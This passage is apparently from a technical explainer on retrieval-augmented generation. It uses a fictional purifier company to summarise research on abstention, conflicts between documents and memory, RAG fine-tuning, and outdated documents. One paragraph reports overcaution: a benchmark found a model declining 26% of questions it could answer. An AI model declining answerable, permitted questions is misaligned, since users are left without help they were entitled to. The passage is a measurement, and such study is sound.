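Retrieval made models much better at abstaining on unanswerable questions, perhaps because a list of four kinds of armour makes it clear that there is no fifth. But they still gave unsupported answers to roughly 30% of these questions. Letting the model search again made this worse and barely improved accuracy. In one case, a model correctly abstained after one search, but when allowed to search again, it found a passage about a different creature and answered from that.

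A separate problem is that models sometimes deny that real things exist. One model replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would provide 0 points, when the correct answer was 4. Tarnholt's system could make the same mistake by telling a customer holding a Tarnholt Mini that the product doesn't exist. Products can reach the shop before their documents reach the archive, so a missing document doesn't show that a product doesn't exist.

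### When the documents lack the answer in a business setting

*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results than the perfect scores on the similarly named *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*. The researchers, who work at China Mobile, started with 491 questions that people had asked business systems in China, in fields such as medicine, law and finance. They combined these with retrieved documents and detailed instructions to make 983 cases, which experts checked. The documents lacked the answer in 227 cases, contradicted each other in 309 and contained irrelevant material in 447.

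The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, reported that the answer was missing in 42.7% of the relevant cases. The worst, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, did so in 6.6%. Recognising contradictions seems to be a different skill. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest on that, at 44.3%, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored 26.9%.

The remaining 57% of Claude's answers were not all false, because Miao and colleagues also count a correct answer from memory as a failure. For example, if the documents mention the Eiffel Tower but don't name France's capital, the answer "Paris" counts as a failure. This rule makes sense for a system that must answer only from company documents, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how often models invent things.

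Several other differences may explain the gap between the two tests. Models have no memorized facts about a fictional firm to answer from. Miao and colleagues constructed 215 of their 227 missing-answer cases. Their prompts also contained about eight requirements each, such as format, tone and citations, and models have trouble meeting so many at once. In the cases with irrelevant documents, the best model met 83.8% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 26.8% of answers.

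Instructions about missing information may not be enough to make models report that an answer is missing. All 13 models detected contradictions more often in cases whose prompts included rules for handling evidence, but only two were significantly better at reporting missing answers. The cases with and without these rules also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rules.

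Thakur and colleagues found no significant relation between a model's release date and how often it responded that it had no answer. With one search, Gemma 4 31B gave that response to 83.3% of the unanswerable questions, while the similarly recent Qwen3.5 27B gave it to 36.0%, or 15.6% when it reasoned first. Their test included no Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) included some newer models, among them Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Across eight models, removing the correct answer from questions on Arctic science raised the abstention rate by only about 5 percentage points. The models had an explicit option to abstain, so the setting differs from a failed search, but the small change suggests that a model's general willingness to abstain is weak evidence of whether it notices a missing answer.

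A high abstention rate can also be a fault, because the model may be declining questions it could answer. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) measured how often models declined when they had enough information. Claude Sonnet 4, which correctly abstained on every contradictory case, also declined 26% of the questions it could have answered, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Tarnholt chose a model only by its abstention on unanswerable questions, customers might get "I don't know" when they asked about the ordinary refund policy.

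Joren and colleagues propose a compromise that leaves the answering model unchanged. A small statistical model estimates the risk of a wrong answer from the answering model's stated confidence and a second model's judgment of whether the passages are sufficient. The system withholds answers above a chosen level of risk. The share of correct answers among those it gave rose by 2% to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. However, for one Gemma model on the hardest dataset, including the judgment about the passages gave no improvement over using confidence alone.

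Joren and colleagues advise against abstaining whenever the passages are insufficient, because models answer many such questions correctly. That objection is weaker for questions about Tarnholt's own warranties, where a correct answer without a supporting passage is mostly luck. Tarnholt could have the model abstain on product questions when the passages are insufficient, and use a looser rule for general questions about air quality.

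### When the answer is there and the model misses it

Models make mistakes even with the right passage in the prompt. In the Minecraft test, the search returned the passage containing the answer for 91% of the answerable questions, but average accuracy was 68.5%. Some of the difference comes from partly correct answers, which earned half credit, and some questions may have needed more than one passage. Joren and colleagues also found that when passages were sufficient, models usually gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. The questions in that study often required the model to combine facts or do arithmetic.

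A wrong answer alone doesn't reveal whether the search or the reading failed. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, separates the two by asking the same model the same questions under four conditions: with no documents, with the passages a search returns, with all the documents, and with only the passages needed for the answer. The share of the possible benefit that a condition $c$ delivers is

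$$R_c=\frac{S_c-S_{\text{none}}}{S_{\text{needed}}-S_{\text{none}}},$$

where $S$ is the score under each condition. Subtracting $S_{\text{none}}$ removes the credit for what the model could already answer. If the needed passages don't raise the score at all, the ratio has no useful meaning.

Xia tested five open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for Qwen3-14B, which range from 0 to 1 and measure how well the words of its answers matched the reference.

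| Model receives | Questions based on Wikipedia | Artificial long documents |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Retrieved passages | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| All documents | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Only the needed passages | 0.80 | 1.00 |

On the Wikipedia questions, retrieval delivered about half the possible benefit:

$$R_{\text{retrieved}}=\frac{0.56-0.30}{0.80-0.30}=0.52 .$$

With all the documents, the figure was 0.78, so the search had probably left out passages the model could have used. These questions needed facts from several passages, but the search kept only three chunks. Stronger searches only narrowed the gap.

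The artificial documents gave the opposite result. The search worked almost perfectly, but the model missed the same information when given the full text. In a larger set of artificial documents, $R$ for the full text fell from 0.98 at about 4,000 tokens to 0.15 at 32,000. Larger and newer models may handle long prompts better, but pasting in a company's whole archive may not fix a poor search.

### Diagnosing the invented warranty

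For the Tarnholt Mini, the fourth condition cannot be met at first, because no document in the archive gives its warranty. The model should have abstained, but it answered "five years". Neither a failed search nor a misread document caused this error.

Tarnholt can still check what would happen once somebody writes the missing document. In a test copy of the archive, it could add a product sheet that gives the Mini a seven-year warranty, which the model is unlikely to guess. It would then ask the question twice, once with only the sheet in the prompt and once through the normal search.

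| Answer with only the sheet | Answer after a search | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years | Seven years | None, so the real archive just needs the document |
| Seven years | Five years, sheet not retrieved | Search |
| Seven years | Five years, sheet retrieved | Reading: other passages distract the model |
| Five years | Either | Reading: the model ignores or misreads the sheet |

The model could get one question right by chance, so Tarnholt would repeat this for many products. Suppose the model gets 10% of the warranties right with no documents, 55% after a search and 90% with only the right sheet. Retrieval then provides $(55-10)/(90-10)=56\%$ of the improvement possible with the right sheet. If the right sheet was missing from the search results for most of the wrong answers, Tarnholt should improve the search before it pays for a better model.

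The test should also include the same questions with the sheets removed. Every specific warranty period the model then gives is invented, and better search can't prevent that.

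## What happens when a fine-tuned model is used with retrieval

Tarnholt could also fine-tune a model on its documents and then connect that model to its folder. Suppose it fine-tuned the model in 2024, when the refund period was 60 days, and the folder now holds only the 2025 policy. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to answer "60 days", but the passage in the prompt gives the period as 30 days.

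Whether this conflict arises depends on what the company trains:

- **Training the search model** changes which passages reach the prompt. Tarnholt could teach it that "Lantern" has to do with returns and not with lamps.
- **Training the answering model on facts** uses questions and answers without documents, so that the model can answer from its weights.
- **Training the answering model to use documents** puts passages in the training prompts, so that the model learns to find answers in whatever text it receives.

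Training on facts is meant to store "60 days" in the model's weights, but training on document use can also store it unintentionally if the old policy appears in enough of the examples.

### Which source wins

*ViAdminShift* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on such conflicts, and reports that older question-answering models relied too much on memorised answers when researchers swapped a name in the passage. Large language models accept a coherent passage that contradicts a memorised answer, but often still give that answer if the prompt also contains evidence for it. If Tarnholt's 2022 policy were still in the folder, it would support the old figure that the model memorised.

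Newer models still have trouble with text that conflicts with their knowledge. In *Task Matters* (2025), GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on questions about a passage when the passage contradicted the model's knowledge in an implausible way.

Those conflicts involve facts from pre-training. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured how fine-tuning affects the outcome in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*. They trained two copies of each of three models on the same 29,000 examples, but included relevant documents with the examples for only one copy. They then asked questions with passages that gave counterfactual answers, and counted how often the models repeated those answers.

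| Base model | Trained without documents | Trained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Models trained without documents still followed the passage more than half the time, but training with documents raised that share by 12 to 21 percentage points. It also changed which text the models attended to. On ordinary questions, the Llama 3.1 copy trained with documents attended most to the passage for 60.6% of the tokens it generated, compared with 23.6% for the copy trained without them.

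Lee, Yoon and colleagues also trained models on false facts, which comes closer to Tarnholt's problem. Models trained without documents memorised the false facts more strongly and forgot more of the original facts. Models trained with documents did better whenever the test included a passage, whether it supported the original fact or the false one, but did worse on questions without a passage.

Training on examples that include documents doesn't guarantee this benefit. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that a model's reliance on the supplied text rises and then falls during instruction fine-tuning. They found that the fall starts early, while scores on standard tests are still rising, so a company that watches only those scores would miss it.

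*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) attributes the fall to training examples whose answers the model has already learned. The model can produce those answers without using the document, so training strengthens its reliance on memory. The paper's remedy is to include documents that contradict what the model has learned. Tarnholt could do this by writing practice policies with refund periods of 12, 45 or 80 days, so that the model could answer correctly only by using the document.

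Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, also found that fine-tuned models became worse at using text in the prompt. The 2024 version proposes using attention to identify the training examples that depend on supplied text, and adding a marker to the prompts in those examples. Users can then include the marker when they want the model to focus on a document.

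Facts edited directly into the weights may be easier to override. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) found that contradictory text in the prompt easily suppressed edited facts. But editing differs from fine-tuning, and none of these experiments trained a model on a company's old policy and then showed it the new one.

### Correcting the balance without training

A system can also give the passage more weight as the model answers. A method called AdaCAD runs the model with and without the retrieved text $C$, and favours answers that the text made more likely:

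$$p_{\text{new}}(y)\propto p(y\mid q,C)\left(\frac{p(y\mid q,C)}{p(y\mid q)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent $\alpha$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. It is 0 when the sets are identical and at most 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms.

Suppose Tarnholt's model assigns "60 days" a probability of 90% without the passage and 55% with it, with the remaining probability on "30 days" in each case. Then $\alpha\approx0.12$. The adjusted values are $0.55\times(0.55/0.90)^{0.12}\approx0.52$ for "60 days" and $0.45\times(0.45/0.10)^{0.12}\approx0.54$ for "30 days", so the answer narrowly changes to "30 days".

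The method works better on some models than on others. In the 2025 version of *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, it raised the conflict score of Llama 3.1 from 60.7% to 70.7% when the model was trained without documents, and from 72.3% to 84.7% when it was trained with them. But it lowered the score of Llama 2 trained without documents from 54.1% to 35.9%.

AdaCAD also can't tell which source is right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that a symmetric measure of disagreement can't settle a conflict, and treats the choice as a Bayesian decision:

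$$\frac{P(\text{passage right}\mid\text{evidence})}{P(\text{weights right}\mid\text{evidence})}=\frac{P(\text{passage right})}{P(\text{weights right})}\times\frac{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{passage right})}{P(\text{evidence}\mid\text{weights right})}.$$

If Tarnholt's folder is right in 19 of every 20 such conflicts, the starting odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the passage. Tarnholt should start from lower odds for questions about EU law, because the model's training data may cover that subject better than the folder does.

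### RAFT and the missing document

Zhang, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *RAFT*, developed an early and influential recipe for training a model to use a company's documents. For Tarnholt it would work like this:

1. Take a question, such as "How long do I have to return a purifier?", and the document that answers it.
2. Add four distractors, which are documents that don't contain the answer, such as a warranty leaflet.
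3. Have a stronger model write an answer that quotes the relevant document, reasons from the quotation and ends with "30 days".
4. In some of the examples, remove the relevant document but leave the distractors and the answer.
5. Fine-tune the model on all the examples in the ordinary way.

Training with distractors prepares the model for imperfect searches. Zhang, Patil and colleagues found that training with only the relevant document gave worse results. In Lee and Yoon's work, the advantage of the document-trained models also shrank as the number of retrieved passages grew, possibly because those models had trained only on relevant text.

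Leaving the relevant document out of a training example forces the model to memorise the answer, because only its weights can supply it. The best share of examples that included the document was 40%, 60% or 100%, depending on the dataset, so leaving it out didn't always help.

The step also carries risks that the RAFT tests didn't measure. If the model hasn't yet learned the fact, the example teaches it to answer without support, as in Kang's experiments on guessing. Under the recipe as written, the answer would still quote the document removed from the prompt, which could teach the model to invent quotations. A model that has learned to answer from memory may also keep doing so after the policy changes.

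Zhang, Patil and colleagues compared RAFT with a Llama 2 7B model trained on questions and answers without documents. The last three tests are about code libraries, and all scores are percentages.

| Test | Fact-trained, no documents | Fact-trained, with documents | RAFT, with documents | RAFT without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed QA | 59.7 | 71.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 |
| HotpotQA | 6.4 | 4.4 | 35.3 | 25.6 |
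| Hugging Face | 61.1 | 42.6 | 74.0 | 59.1 |
| Torch Hub | 84.9 | 82.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| TensorFlow Hub | 86.6 | 60.3 | 86.9 | 83.2 |

Giving documents to the fact-trained model lowered its score on four of the five tests. Its training prompts had never included documents, so it may have handled them badly. When asked for a screenwriter, for example, it gave the title of a film mentioned in the documents. The lower scores therefore don't show that the model favored what it had learned in training over what the documents said.

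RAFT avoided this damage, but on the last two tests it did no better than the fact-trained model did without documents. Its larger gains on HotpotQA and Hugging Face came partly from the reasoning in the training answers.

### PA-RAG

*Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation* (Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues, 2025) tested one of RAFT's risks on an IBM technical manual. The researchers trained one model with irrelevant passages for every question on three chapters and relevant passages for every question on the other two. They compared it with a model trained on a mixture of both for every chapter, and measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer.

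When the search found relevant passages for the first three chapters, the model's recall was 76.0%, compared with 79.9% for the mixed model. The model had partly learned to ignore passages about those chapters. When the search failed for the other two chapters, its recall was 68.1%, compared with 75.0% for the mixed model, because it had relied on passages and memorised less.

The proposed remedy, PA-RAG, gives each training question several differently worded answers, 4.6 on average, and randomly pairs them with relevant or irrelevant passages. To protect against forgetting, it also puts a phrase identifying the domain in front of each question and adds general prompts with the model's own earlier answers to the training data for rehearsal.

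Bhushan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on two manuals published after its pre-training, and retrieved five passages per question from 34 documents. The table shows the share of answers about the first manual that the model Mixtral judged correct. The last column shows the change in average score on four general tests.

| Model | Search missed the right chapter | Search found the right chapter | Change on general tests |
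|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with retrieval | 61.1% | 93.4% | – |
| Fact-trained, no retrieval | 83.8% | 84.1% | −5.7 points |
| Fact-trained, with retrieval | 71.9% | 86.8% | −5.7 points |
| RAFT | 76.0% | 87.2% | −5.4 points |
| PA-RAG | 91.0% | 98.1% | −1.2 points |

When the search worked, the original model scored higher than both the fact-trained model and RAFT, whether Mixtral or Llama 3.3 was the judge. Both kinds of fine-tuning had therefore made the model worse at using retrieved passages. Only PA-RAG scored higher than the original model when the search worked, by 4.7 points with Mixtral as the judge and 2 with Llama. Its lead was about 30 points when the search failed, so most of its advantage on this manual came from facts stored in its weights.

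Removing the different wordings had the largest effect, lowering overall accuracy from 95.3% to 84.9%. Removing the rehearsal hardly affected accuracy but lowered scores on the general tests by a further 1.9 points. The identifier made little difference, and Llama rated the model slightly higher without it.

These results probably overstate how well the trained models perform. Mixtral generated the questions and answers, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so the two sets may cover many of the same facts. The general tests include mathematics and common sense, but they don't measure whether training damaged the models' knowledge of related facts, such as the EU's 14-day withdrawal period. No test paired a learned fact with a passage that updated it. A model that has thoroughly learned "30 days" helps Tarnholt when a search fails, but it could become a problem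 when the policy changes again.

### Training on true and fictitious documents

Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, trained a model to ignore false passages. Each of their 1,653 examples contained a question, a genuine passage, a fictitious passage and a target answer. GPT-4o wrote the fictitious passage, and it wrote the target answer using only the genuine one. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 80% of the examples and tested it on 10%.

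Accuracy rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, or from 38 wrong answers to 3 out of about 165. The judge, again GPT-4o, counted an answer as accurate if it added nothing to the genuine passage, so it could accept a partial answer or reject one that included a true detail from the model's memory. Helpfulness scores also rose, so the model wasn't just giving shorter or emptier answers.

It's less clear what the model learned. It had no way to check which passage was true, so it may have learned to recognize GPT-4o's writing. The researchers acknowledge that artificial documents may differ from real retrieval errors. They also didn't train a comparison model on the genuine passages alone, so some of the improvement could have come from learning to stick to the supplied text.

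Tarnholt's 2022 policy is a real document in the same style as the 2025 one, so the ability to recognise invented text would not help a model reject it. Tarnholt would need training pairs that resemble its real documents, where only the date or the stated customers show which one applies.

### A better-trained search model

Developers can train a search model on a question $q$, a relevant passage $p^+$ and an irrelevant one $p^-$. The usual loss is

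$$L=\log\left(1+e^{(S(q,p^-)-S(q,p^+))/\tau}\right),$$

where $S$ measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how much differences in similarity matter. Suppose a question about Lantern scores 12 with Tarnholt's returns manual and 12.5 with a page about lamps. With $\tau=1$, the loss is about 0.97. If training raises the manual's score to 14.5, the loss falls to about 0.13.

*A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Lawton, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) compares training the search and answering models separately, together and in two phases. All three approaches improved answers about equally but required different amounts of computation.

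A better search model doesn't always help, however. In *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026) built a system to answer questions about 947 AI policy documents. They trained the search model as above, and they also trained the answering model, Mistral 7B, to use documents. The training data for the answering model were people's choices between pairs of answers to 2,000 questions, with the source document in the prompt. The final test had 300 questions.

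| Search model | Answering model | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original Mistral | 0.581 |
| Original | Original Mistral | 0.605 |
| Trained | Original Mistral | 0.580 |
| Original | Trained Mistral | 0.601 |
| Trained | Trained Mistral | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

Training both models gave the lowest accuracy, although many of the differences among the Mistral systems could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did much better even without any documents, but the researchers didn't test it with retrieval.

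One possible explanation is that training the search model left the answering model with fewer relevant passages. Training raised the share of relevant passages found in the top five results from 22% to between 27% and 30%. But the system gave the answering model twenty passages, and the share found in the top twenty fell from 59% to about 48–51%. This comparison slightly favours the original search model, because the researchers had labelled only passages that it ranked in its top fifty. Still, the study is weaker evidence that good retrieval fails to help than its title suggests.

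### When the relevant document was absent

Some of the policy questions were about documents missing from the collection. One question was which section of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 created AI research institutes. The search returned earlier years' acts, and the answering model sometimes presented their contents as those of the 2026 act. Mathur and colleagues saw this error only before the answering model was trained on people's preferences, which suggests that the training helped.

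In another case, retrieval returned documents from the United States, Singapore, China and Australia for a question about South Korea. The model answered as if they described South Korea. In similar cases, it answered that the relevant document was missing and named the countries correctly.

Mathur and colleagues conclude that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident hallucinations when documents were missing. They give examples but don't count how often this happened with each search model. A plausible explanation for the effect is that a better search model finds closer substitutes for the missing document, such as last year's act, which looks more like an answer than an unrelated law does.

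### Gains from skill and gains from facts

An experiment on court decisions helps separate the two. In *Evaluating RAG System Performance*, Dige, Willes and Emerson fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on tasks built from 500 decisions of the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, then asked about those cases and about 100 later ones that the model hadn't seen. The scores run from 0 to 1 and combine factual agreement with similarity of meaning.

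| System | Cases used in training | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.284 | 0.291 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.336 | 0.356 |
| Original model with retrieval | 0.562 | 0.524 |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieval | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Fine-tuned model with retrieval and a trained search model | 0.546 | 0.552 |

With retrieval, fine-tuning raised the score by 0.020 on the cases used in training and by 0.056 on new ones. If it had helped mainly by teaching facts, the gain should have been larger on the training cases. The model had probably learned how to answer legal questions, or how the reference answers were written. The uncertainty in each score is about 0.02, so even the larger gain isn't certain.

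Dige and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-4 on news from late 2023. Only the newer version's training data reached that period. Without retrieval, the newer version scored 0.085 higher than the older one, but with retrieval its lead was only 0.014. When retrieval supplies the facts, having them in the weights too seems to add little.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives some evidence that facts learned in training can still help when a model uses retrieval. Continued pre-training on synthetic text about a small document collection raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy without access to the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the improvement that retrieval gave. Combining the two worked better than retrieval alone, even though the search almost always found the right text. The training may have taught the model how facts in the collection relate to one another, which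 a few retrieved passages might not show.

Combining both kinds of training in one run may involve a trade-off. When Lee, Yoon and colleagues trained Llama 2 to predict the text of the documents as well as the answers, its score on conflicting passages fell from 75.1% to 55.8%, almost as low as when it was trained without documents. For Llama 3.1, the score fell from 72.3% to 67.0%. A half-and-half mixture of examples with and without documents gave the best balance in a single model. Training two models separately and choosing between them by whether a passage was available raised the average score only from 55.6 to 56.7.

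For Tarnholt, training a model to use documents looks safer than training it on refund periods, because the skill remains useful when the policy changes. But most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may already use documents well enough that the training adds little. The studies also don't include the comparison Tarnholt needs most, which would train the same model on facts, on document use or on both, then test each version with updated policies, missing documents and public facts the model knew before fine-tuning.

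Tarnholt could run a small version itself. It would change the refund period to 47 days in a test copy of the policy, put that copy in the prompt, and count how often each model still answers "30 days". It would also ask again without the policy, as in the warranty test.

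## How outdated documents override correct answers

A retrieved document can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Suppose Tarnholt has trained its model on the 2025 policy, so the model answers "30 days" when it has no document. A customer then asks about a new order, the search returns only the 2022 policy, and the model answers "60 days". This happens only if the search ranks the old policy above the new one and the model follows the old policy over what it learned in training.

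### Why a search returns the wrong version

Tarnholt's two policies are about equally similar to most questions about refunds, and naming the version in the question barely helps. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Version 2.0 lacks the "bias" setting that version 2.1 added to one component. For a question about the setting's default value in version 2.0, the search ranked the version 2.0 page last of seven. Later pages describe the setting, which makes them more similar to the question, and "2.0" is too small a part of the question to outweigh that.

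Shams (2026), in *LayerRAG-Bench*, measured the problem on 80 invented company policies, each in a current and a superseded version. A plain keyword search ranked the right document first for 53% of 240 questions about the current versions. A search that always found the right policy but chose between its two versions at random would do about as well.

A re-ranker could correct the order by taking dates into account. *FRESCO* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 re-rankers on questions about facts that had changed, such as who coaches a football club. For each question, the re-ranker ordered 51 dated passages from Wikipedia. One passage gave the current answer, and the others were either outdated or came from a current page but didn't contain the answer. The score is the average of 100 divided by the rank of the right passage, so a re-ranker that always placed it second would score 50.

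When the question explicitly asked for the latest fact, re-rankers scored between 24 and 66. GPT-4o scored 49.5, although it placed the right passage in the top five 99% of the time. A RAG system would therefore usually include the current passage in the prompt, but often below a wrong one. The best re-ranker, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, dropped from 66 to 59 when only the verb tense showed that the question was about the present.

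Outdated passages made up 84% to 98% of the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the right one. An and colleagues conclude that re-rankers favour older text with more relevant detail. But this share also depends on how many of all 50 wrong passages were outdated, so the scores are better evidence of the problem.

### When a model gives up a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues measured how often an outdated document changes a correct answer. They collected 317 reversals, cases where official guidance was once correct but a later source replaced it. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. In a well-known legal reversal, the US Supreme Court in 2024 overruled *Chevron*, a decision that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades.

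The researchers first asked each question without a document and kept only those the model answered correctly. They then asked again with one genuine but outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is

$$P=\frac{\text{answers that were right without the document and not right with it}}{\text{answers that were right without the document}} .$$

The researchers varied the document's heading and whether the prompt told the model to trust the document. The table gives poisoning rates on medical questions for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

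| Heading and instruction | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral heading with the year, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current" heading, no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Neutral heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current" heading, told to follow the document | 66% | 76% |

The instruction read, in part, "if it conflicts with prior knowledge, follow the dated documentation". With the neutral heading, adding the instruction turned 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none. Of Llama's 35 failures with the instruction, 32 repeated the old recommendation and the other three were unclear.

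A model that relies on an old document under this instruction is following the prompt, so the rates of 30% and 37% better measure misplaced trust. The higher rates still matter in practice because RAG prompts usually include an instruction to answer from the passages.

The next table gives poisoning rates in all four fields. The researchers used the instruction for the four open models. They don't say which instruction they gave GPT-5.5, but it was probably the same one, since they used that wording throughout their behavioural tests.

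| Model | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 26% | 11% | 13% |

GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document. In medicine, it lost 74 of its 83 correct answers when given an outdated document, so knowing the answer gave it little protection there. Its software and policy figures come from only 18 and 15 questions. Larger models didn't consistently keep more of their correct answers.

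Trusting the document works well when the document is current. With up-to-date medical documents and the same instruction, six Qwen and Llama models kept all their correct answers and corrected 97% to 100% of their wrong ones. Telling a model to distrust its documents would lose these gains.

Asking the model whether a document is outdated doesn't solve the problem either. When Ahmed and colleagues did this in a separate prompt, Llama labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated documents as uncertain and only one as superseded. Of 49 documents that Qwen had labelled as uncertain, 36 still led it to give up a correct answer.

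### The same document on two dates

An old document is sometimes the right one to follow. Tarnholt's 2022 policy, for example, still covers orders from December 2024. To test whether models can identify when an old document applies, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old guidance stopped applying. They gave the model the same document and question twice, changing only the question's date from one when the guidance was valid to one when it no longer was. Each time, the model chose between the old and the new answer.

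The score is the share of old answers on the first date minus the share on the second, in percentage points. A perfect model would score 100, and one that ignored the date would score 0. In two other versions of the test, the prompt also stated when the guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
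|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases when the end date was stated. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases with the sentence and in all 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. A document from 2018 and a question from 2024 don't show whether the guidance changed in between, so that information has to come from the model's training data. The data may include a reversal in medicine, but it wouldn't include Tarnholt's change to a private policy.

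The researchers also looked for the parts of the large models that use the end date. They copied activations from the prompt with the earlier question date into the prompt with the later one. Copying the date's representation at the first layer shifted the answer almost exactly as much as changing the date would. This is expected because the date was the only difference between the two prompts.

One group of attention heads, the units that work in parallel inside an attention part, carried 39% of the effect when Llama-3.1-70B judged whether a document still applied. The same heads carried 36% when the model compared two ordinary dates and 35% when it compared a number with a threshold. The model may therefore check a stated end date with a simple comparison, which it can't make if the prompt gives only the year of publication.

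### Choosing between two dated versions

A search often returns both the old and new versions of a fact, and sometimes one page contains several versions. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (Özer and Yıldız, 2025) tested this with Temporal Wiki, a set of questions such as which team a basketball player was on in 2014. Three open models were retested on the questions each had answered correctly without help. They answered only 76% to 78% correctly when given the most recent Wikipedia page about the subject, and 81% to 90% when given only passages retrieved from that page.

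One remedy is to have the model first list every relevant fact on the page with its date, then answer from that list. Models that did this kept 90% to 92% of their correct answers. Some of the losses may come from ordinary errors in reading long pages rather than from outdated facts, but the list helps with both problems.

Dates can also mislead a model if they are the wrong kind. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, each with the time of the edit that produced it. They added a collection date, the day someone saved a copy. This date doesn't affect the content, since saving an old page today doesn't update it.

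One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The researchers asked it with two prompts that differed only in the collection dates:

| Version | Edited | Team | Collected, prompt A | Collected, prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 August 2024 | Columbus Blue Jackets | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Newer | 8 July 2025 | Boston Bruins | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

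The right answer is Boston in both cases. Across 595 pages, five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored 38 to 51 percentage points lower with prompts like B than with prompts like A. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77% to 28%. When a model was right with A but wrong with B, it usually gave the answer from the older version.

The models seem to have favoured the version whose collection date matched the date of the question. The effect was similar, at 29 to 40 points, when the other version's collection date was the day before the question instead of the day after. Something like this could happen at Tarnholt if its system saved the 2025 policy the day before a question, then copied the 2022 policy from an old website on the day of the question. When both collection dates were months after the question, swapping them changed accuracy by less than 3 points for questions about the later version.

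Instructions didn't help. On a separate set of 128 pages, the researchers told the models not to use the collection date to choose between versions, and the loss was still 38 to 51 points. When they explained that both texts were archived copies and that saving an old copy doesn't update it, the loss was 42 to 58 points. With invented companies and people, which the models couldn't have learned about, the loss was 92 to 96 points.

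Even an accurate collection date can lower a model's score. When both versions carried the same true date, three of the five models scored 9 to 15 points lower than when the prompt omitted it. The simplest fix is to leave out collection dates and any other date that doesn't affect which version applies.

Reasoning before answering reduced Qwen3.5-35B's loss from 30 points to 11, but Nemotron 3 Nano lost 52 points even with reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost at most 2.3 points on the Wikipedia pages. On the invented records, Claude lost 14 points at low reasoning effort, mostly because it gave longer answers that didn't exactly match the reference. All but one of its 256 answers under the less favourable dates included the current fact.

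These small losses are hard to compare with GPT-5.5's loss of 74 correct medical answers because the two tasks are very different. The Wikipedia prompts always contained the current version and the dates of both edits, so the models had the information they needed to choose correctly. GPT-5.5 received only the outdated document, and the prompt probably told it to follow that document over its own knowledge. The newer models may also be better at handling old documents, but neither study gave both tasks to the same model.

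For Tarnholt, this suggests that a strong model will usually answer correctly if the search returns both policies with clear dates. Even a strong model may fail if the search returns only the 2022 policy.

### Ranking newer documents higher

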